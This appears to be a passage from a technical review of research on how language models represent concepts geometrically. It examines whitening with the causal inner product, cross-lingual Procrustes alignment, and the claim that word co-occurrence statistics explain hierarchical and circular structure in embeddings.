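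The corners for more similar languages lie closer together, which is more promising evidence, but shared tokens would have the same effect. If two equally long lists of otherwise unrelated words had a quarter of their tokens in common, their averages would be 13 per cent closer together than without the overlap. The study reports no shuffled lists or split samples for the families, so the plots add little to the case for hierarchical orthogonality.

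### Whitened Causal Alignment

Whitened Causal Alignment, a three-step method from May 2026, is meant to use the causal inner product to predict a concept's direction in one language from its direction in another.

1. Compute an uncentred, regularised matrix Σ from the unembedding vectors and use it to whiten the representations of both languages.
2. Put matched vectors from the two languages in the rows of X and Y, and find the rotation R that makes XR as close as possible to Y. This is the orthogonal Procrustes problem. If the singular value decomposition of XᵀY is UDVᵀ, the solution is R = UVᵀ.
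3. Apply R to a whitened concept direction from the first language and compare the result with the direction for the same concept in the second.

Whitening affects the predictions here only because step 2 restricts R to rotations (including reflections). If R could be any matrix, and there were enough matched vectors to determine it, ordinary least squares would give the same predictions with or without whitening, because the fitted matrix would compensate for the change of coordinates. A rotation cannot stretch the space, so whitening changes which maps are possible and how much each direction contributes to the error.

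The researchers tested the method on 17 models and four language pairs: English–French, Spanish–German, French–German and French–Spanish. The covariance matrix Σ used for whitening can be written as QΛQᵀ, where the columns of Q are its principal axes and Λ contains the variance along each. The main control keeps Λ but replaces Q with random axes, so it stretches and shrinks the space by the same amounts but in directions unrelated to the vocabulary.

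The real axes did no better than the random ones (p = 0.95). The researchers conclude that the method works as spectral regularisation, so any benefit comes from the rescaling and not from the directions in which it acts. This counts against the practical value of the causal inner product, since everything Σ can encode about particular concepts depends on its axes. However, a p-value does not measure the size of a difference, and the test could have missed a small advantage.

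The control is stricter than a comparison with unwhitened alignment, because in that comparison any benefit from rescaling alone would count in favor of the causal inner product. Shared words are also less of a concern than in the heatmap, because the real and random versions use the same words. But the experiment assumes the causal inner product and measures how well concepts transfer, not whether separable concepts are perpendicular. Its negative result therefore does not contradict the finding that such concepts are nearly perpendicular in Qwen3-4B and LLaMA-2.

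### Words and contexts need opposite matrices

The theory prescribes different whitening for words and contexts. If Σ now stands for Cov(γ), the conversion used for steering, λ̄ = Σ⁻¹γ̄, gives for any two concepts W and Z

λ̄_WᵀΣλ̄_Z = γ̄_WᵀΣ⁻¹γ̄_Z.

The causal inner product between context directions uses Σ, not its inverse. Whitening multiplies a context direction by Σ^(1/2) and a word direction by Σ^(−1/2).

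Using the wrong root can make orthogonal directions appear non-orthogonal. For example, suppose Σ has variances 4 and 1 along two axes, and two concepts have word directions (2, 1) and (2, −1), which are orthogonal under Σ⁻¹. Their context directions, (0.5, 1) and (0.5, −1), are orthogonal under Σ but have a cosine of −0.88 under Σ⁻¹.

*Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* uses the correct matrix square root to whiten differences between contexts. At the last layer, the whitened length of such a difference is the standard deviation, across the vocabulary, of the logit changes that the difference produces.

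Whitened Causal Alignment uses an inverted matrix, and the accompanying experiments mostly take concept directions from activations, the vectors a model computes as it processes text. If the alignment test also applied Σ^(−1/2) to activations, it did not use the inner product the theory prescribes for them. Its failure would then be evidence against this method, but much weaker evidence against Park and colleagues' proposal.

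The same researchers report a pattern that fits the theory better. They scored whether a direction lies mainly along the high-variance or the low-variance axes of the unembedding vectors. The score is negative when the high-variance axes account for a smaller share of the direction than of the variance. In Gemma-2-2B, directions built from word pairs averaged +0.07, while directions built from activations averaged −0.39. Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ should shift a direction towards the low-variance axes, because it shrinks the high-variance components most. In the two-dimensional example, the first axis's share of the squared length falls from 80 per cent for (2, 1) to 20 per cent for (0.5, 1).

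This is some evidence for the relation λ̄ = Σ⁻¹γ̄ over the simpler one in which word and context directions are the same. The evidence is only qualitative, because random directions also tend to have negative scores. In 13 of the 17 models, activation directions were more concentrated in the low-variance axes than matched random directions were. A direct test would compare each measured context direction with Σ⁻¹γ̄ for the same concept.

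### Layers before the last

Even the correct matrix is justified only at the last layer. An activation h from an earlier layer must first pass through the rest of the network. A small change δ in h changes the final context embedding by approximately Jδ, where J is the Jacobian of the remaining layers in that context. The size of the resulting change in logits therefore depends on JᵀΣJ, not on Σ alone, and J varies with the layer and the text.

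Transformers add each layer's output to a running vector, so part of an earlier activation reaches the end directly. This may make Σ a useful approximation in late layers, but researchers have to establish that by experiment. In the study of Whitened Causal Alignment, the score for activation directions averaged −0.277 at the last layer and −0.295 halfway through the models. The low-variance pattern is just as strong in the middle layers, where the derivation does not apply, so the relation λ̄ = Σ⁻¹γ̄ cannot fully explain it.

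Marinov and colleagues estimate their heatmap from unembedding vectors, which avoids this difficulty. Their steering experiments are less clear because they don't name the layer where they added directions to the model's internal representations. Steering shifted the log-odds of the target words in the expected direction but gave limited control over generated text. If they steered at the last layer, the shift would not be independent evidence of separability, because adding any fixed direction there necessarily produces a steady shift.

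### Orthogonality and usefulness

A Procrustes map rotates one space onto another. Rotation preserves angles, so the map can transfer concepts between spaces that arrange them in the same way, even if the concepts are not perpendicular. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) used Procrustes maps to move facts between models that were each trained on a single language. In one test, inserting a rotated English activation switched the other model's answer to the intended capital city in 85 per cent of cases, compared with about 50 per cent for random vectors. Unrotated activations sometimes had the opposite effect. These results support a common structure across the models but do not measure the angles between separable concepts.

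Making concepts more orthogonal does not necessarily make them more useful. *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings* (2025) compared human ratings of words with the words' projections on 28 semantic features. The correlations ranged from 0.3 to 0.7, and Park and colleagues' whitening lowered them. The paper attributes this drop to the loss of associations between features, which people draw on in their judgements. A researcher may still want to remove these associations to change one concept without changing another, but doing so makes human judgements harder to predict.

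## Word co-occurrence as an explanation of the hierarchical pattern

Whitening and nested word lists account for many of the right angles in Gemma-2B, but they do not explain why held-out animal words project strongly on the animal vector. Park and colleagues explain this by the vector's role, which is to make animal words more likely without favouring mammals over birds. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, by Andres Nava and Matthieu Wyart, accepts that the hierarchical pattern is real but argues that it can arise from something simpler, how often words appear near each other in text. On this view, the pattern requires neither exactly perpendicular concept directions nor a mechanism devoted to hierarchies.

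### From word counts to a tree

The argument starts with word2vec, a method from 2013 that learns a vector for each word from the words around it. Let Pᵢⱼ be the probability of finding words i and j close together in a text, and let Pᵢ and Pⱼ be their separate probabilities. The matrix M measures how far the pair departs from chance:

Mᵢⱼ = (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / [½(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ)].

An entry of M is zero if the two words co-occur as often as chance predicts and positive if they co-occur more often. Word2vec approximately learns vectors whose dot products reproduce M. We can also compute such vectors directly from the eigenvectors of M, which are the vectors that M only scales, each by a factor called its eigenvalue. Each eigenvector, multiplied by the square root of its eigenvalue, gives one coordinate for every word. If the embedding has fewer dimensions than there are words, it keeps the eigenvectors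 with the largest eigenvalues.

Nava and Wyart assume that the average Mᵢⱼ depends only on the distance between the two words in WordNet, measured in links, and that it falls as the distance grows. In English Wikipedia, the average falls roughly as 1.967 × exp(−1.235 × distance), so each extra link reduces it to about 29 per cent of its previous value. Individual pairs can differ greatly from this average. For example, "dog" and "leash" are far apart in WordNet but often appear together.

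A small example shows how the tree gets into the vectors. Take two animals and two plants, with invented values of M.

| | owl | trout | daisy | oak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| owl | 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| trout | 0.5 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| daisy | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| oak | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 |

This matrix has the following eigenvectors, shown before scaling to length one.

| Eigenvalue | Eigenvector | What it separates |
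|---|---|---|
| 1.7 | (1, 1, 1, 1) | nothing |
| 1.3 | (1, 1, −1, −1) | animals from plants |
| 0.5 | (1, −1, 0, 0) | owl from trout |
| 0.5 | (0, 0, 1, −1) | daisy from oak |

The coarse split has a larger eigenvalue than the two fine ones, and it is perpendicular to both. For instance, the dot product of (1, 1, −1, −1) and (1, −1, 0, 0) is 1 − 1 = 0.

The same right angle appears between differences of word vectors. "Owl" gets the coordinates (0.65, 0.57, 0.5, 0), "trout" (0.65, 0.57, −0.5, 0), "daisy" (0.65, −0.57, 0, 0.5) and "oak" (0.65, −0.57, 0, −0.5). The average animal minus the average plant is (0, 1.14, 0, 0), and owl − trout is (0, 0, 1, 0). These differences are perpendicular by part (c) of Theorem 8, because "owl" and "trout" have the same relation to the plants and to each other. A two-dimensional embedding would keep only the first two coordinates, so it would still separate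 animals from plants but would give "owl" and "trout" the same vector.

Nava and Wyart prove the general result for perfect binary trees, in which every word above the bottom level has exactly two children.

1. If M depends only on distance, exchanging the two branches below any word leaves M unchanged. The eigenvectors can therefore be chosen so that each either has one value per level of the tree or contrasts the two branches below a single word.
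2. The matrix for splits at the top of a large subtree contains the matrix for a smaller subtree as its upper-left corner. Its largest eigenvalue is therefore at least as large.
3. The leading contrasts consequently appear in order from coarse to fine, such as animal against plant before bird against fish.

Real counts are noisy, and the eigenvalues for coarse and fine splits can be close. If we put the curve fitted to Wikipedia into the four-word example, the eigenvalues become 2.16, 2.11, 1.80 and 1.80. The eigenvalue for the coarse split is then only 17 per cent larger than those for the fine splits, so fairly small errors in the counts could mix the coarse and fine splits.

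### Fifteen-word trees from WordNet

Nava and Wyart needed many symmetric trees to test the prediction, and WordNet does not supply these ready-made. They kept nouns that are single tokens in Gemma's vocabulary and gave each synset one word, preferring words with few other meanings. This left 11,735 synsets. When a synset had several parents, they kept only the parent that placed it deepest in the hierarchy. They then removed the synsets without a suitable word and connected each remaining synset to its nearest remaining ancestor.

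The researchers drew perfect binary subtrees from this tree, each with three levels below the root, or 15 words. A subtree might start from "organism", divide into "plant" and "animal", and divide twice more. Only 21 root words had enough suitable descendants. For each root, the researchers sampled up to 5,000 subtrees uniformly from all the valid ones.

For every tree they computed the 15 × 15 matrix of dot products between the word vectors, and compared its eigenvectors with those predicted from the fitted curve. Bird against fish and flower against tree have the same predicted eigenvalue, so any mixture of these two contrasts is an equally good eigenvector. Nava and Wyart therefore compared whole subspaces. If the columns of U and V are the first k measured and predicted eigenvectors, the fit is

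g(k) = (1/k) ‖UᵀV‖²,

where ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries. The value is 1 if the two subspaces coincide and k/15 on average if one of them is random.

The study used two shuffles as controls. The global shuffle reassigns vectors to words across the entire vocabulary. The within-tree shuffle keeps the same 15 vectors and only exchanges their places in the tree. The second control is stricter because it preserves all the similarities between the vectors, including any that exist merely because the words are nouns.

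The word2vec vectors, which Nava and Wyart computed from the Wikipedia counts, and Gemma-2B's unembedding vectors both fitted the predictions better than either control. The result also held with a different decay curve. Using smaller trees of seven words raised the number of usable roots to 144, and the fit was better than for the within-tree control for most of them. The researchers also recorded activations in the middle layers of Gemma-2B and Llama-3.2-1B for one-word prompts such as "Animal". The fit there was much weaker, but still better than for the controls.

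This is cleaner evidence of a hierarchy in Gemma's vectors than the angles between WordNet categories. Each point in the tree is one word with one vector, so there are no nested lists, and no word appears beside its own plural. The within-tree shuffle also rules out a general resemblance among nouns as the explanation. But the test shows only that similarity between words follows the WordNet tree, which is a weaker result than the exact right angles of Theorem 8.

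### What whitening does to the order

Nava and Wyart whitened Gemma's vectors in their main test, and whitening could have erased the order they were looking for. In a word2vec embedding, coarse splits have larger variances than fine ones, and whitening makes those variances equal. If we whiten the four-word example, centring removes the first coordinate and the other three end up with equal variance. Every pair of words then has a cosine of −1/3, so "owl" is no closer to "trout" than to "oak".

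This does not happen in Gemma because the researchers computed the whitening from the whole vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens. The variance is equal across all those tokens but can still be uneven among 15 chosen words. Nava and Wyart also repeated the test with centred but unwhitened vectors, and the fit again exceeded both controls. The coarse-to-fine order in Gemma therefore does not depend on the causal inner product.

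### Park and colleagues' angle test on artificial vectors

Nava and Wyart also repeated the test of part (a), measuring the cosine between a parent's vector P and the difference C − P for each child C. They used the same discriminant estimator and 70 per cent samples as Park and colleagues. Besides Gemma's vectors, they tested artificial ones, built so that the dot product of any two words' vectors depends only on the words' distance in WordNet.

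The cosines were close to zero for both sets, though they varied more for the artificial vectors. With random parents, the cosines were well away from zero. That control is weak, because an unrelated parent produces a negative cosine almost automatically. The appendix adds shuffled vectors for chains of categories, and their cosines also moved away from zero.

The artificial vectors contain no concept directions trained or designed for steering. Nava and Wyart are therefore right that near-zero cosines in Gemma are not evidence that the model has such directions. The experiment gives less support to their further claim that co-occurrence produces the pattern. The tree came entirely from WordNet, and Wikipedia supplied only the two numbers in the decay curve. Any process that made similarity fall with WordNet distance could have given the same result, whether or not it involved word counts.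 Running the angle test on the word2vec vectors from the actual Wikipedia counts would test the claim more directly, because those counts include the pairs that do not follow the tree.

### Months, years and states

Evidence from other kinds of words supports the broader idea that a model's geometry follows the symmetries of word counts. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) studied months, historical years and US states in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*. Nava and Wyart are among the paper's five authors, so the two groups are not independent.

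In Wikipedia, how often two months appear together depends mainly on how far apart they are in the year. Shifting every month forward by one therefore leaves the matrix M nearly unchanged, much as swapping two branches leaves a tree unchanged. The eigenvectors of a matrix with this shift symmetry are sine and cosine waves. The slowest waves have the largest eigenvalues, and plotting the slowest sine against the slowest cosine puts the months on a circle in calendar order. Karkada and colleagues found this circle in word vectors from Wikipedia and in the internal activations of Gemma 2 2B. For US states, the leading eigenvectors varied slowly across the map.

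They then set the entries of M for every pair of months to zero, as if months co-occurred with each other only by chance. With 1,000-dimensional vectors and a vocabulary of 25,000 words, the months still formed a circle in the right order. They still differed in which seasonal words they co-occurred with, such as "ski" with December and "beach" with August. In a smaller test, adding ten seasonal words was enough to restore the order of the months, but adding the number words from "one" to "seventeen" was not.

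This makes the co-occurrence account of hierarchies more plausible. Even if "owl" and "trout" rarely appear together, they can have similar vectors because both appear near words such as "prey" and "species". But the paper does not test hierarchies, and it describes the geometry that Park and colleagues found for them as still unexplained.

Karkada and colleagues also point out that co-occurrence counts do not fully determine the angles between word vectors. Standard word2vec has separate vectors for words and contexts, and the counts determine the word vectors only up to an invertible linear map. The softmax in a language model leaves the same freedom. To obtain definite angles, they assume an initialisation from which gradient descent keeps the word and context vectors matched. The co-occurrence account therefore depends partly on how the model is trained, as does the theory that gradient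 descent favours Euclidean right angles.

### Where the account differs from Theorem 8

Theorem 8 assumes a sharp division between members and non-members of a category, so "robin" and "truck" are equally far outside the mammal category. If similarity instead falls gradually with distance in the tree, "robin" should project more strongly than "truck" onto the mammal direction.

The two accounts also differ on part (a) when the branches are unequal. Suppose that animals consist of mammals and birds, that two words from the same group have an average dot product of b, and that two words from different groups have an average of c. Let mammals make up a share p of the animal words. If the category vectors are plain averages of long lists, then

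Pᵀ(C − P) = (1 − p)(2p − 1)(b − c),

where C is the mammal vector. This is zero only if the two groups are equally large or b equals c. The larger group has more influence on the animal vector and so projects on it more strongly.

The table gives predictions for b = 0.5 and c = 0.1, with a dot product of zero between animals and trucks. These values are for unwhitened vectors, and neither Nava and Wyart nor Karkada and colleagues calculate them.

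| Measurement | Exact concept vectors | Similarity falls with distance |
|---|---|---|
| Projection of mammals on the mammal vector | 1 | 1 |
| Projection of birds on the mammal vector | 0 | 0.2 |
| Projection of trucks on the mammal vector | 0 | 0 |
| Parent–child cosine, two equal groups | 0 | 0 |
| Parent–child cosine, child with 80% of the parent's words | 0 | +0.44 |
| Parent–child cosine, child with 20% of the parent's words | 0 | −0.44 |

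Unequal branches may be one reason even the noise-free artificial vectors gave cosines that were not exactly zero. The discriminant estimator should reduce this effect because it gives less weight to certain directions, including the contrast between mammals and birds. Park and colleagues chose the estimator because their theory requires equal projections, so it tends to bring the vectors closer to what the theory predicts.

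Whitening narrows the difference further. Suppose a vocabulary contains only the words at the bottom of a symmetric tree, and its embedding keeps every split down to a certain level and none below it. Words that no remaining split separates then have identical vectors. If there are B such groups of equal size, any two groups have a cosine of −1/(B − 1) after whitening, which is practically zero for a thousand groups. This turns the gradual decline into the sharp division that Theorem 4 requires, so under these ideal conditions whitened co-occurrence vectors would satisfy Theorem 8 almost exactly. Gemma does not meet these conditions, and its bird and mammal vectors remain similar even after whitening, as expected under the co-occurrence account. But Park and colleagues also count this similarity as a prediction of their theory, since they take both vectors to contain the animal vector. The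 exact theorems do not imply the similarity, but it is expected under both explanations and so does not distinguish between them.

The departures from a right angle would be more informative. For several hundred WordNet categories, one could measure Pᵀ(C − P) in Gemma and in word2vec vectors from the Wikipedia counts, whitening both and using plain averages. The two P's should come from separate samples of the parent's words, and C from a third, so that the length of a list does not affect the result. If Theorem 8 holds and the departures are noise, Gemma's values should be unrelated to those from Wikipedia. If co-occurrence shapes the geometry, a category whose words often appear near words from the rest of the parent category should have a positive value in both.

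A correlation of this kind would still not prove that the counts are the cause, because a model that represents hierarchies for some other reason might depart from them in similar ways. Training models on altered texts would test this directly. The experiment with months suggests that deleting every sentence containing both "owl" and "trout" would change little. An effective alteration would also have to change how often each word appears with the rest of the vocabulary.
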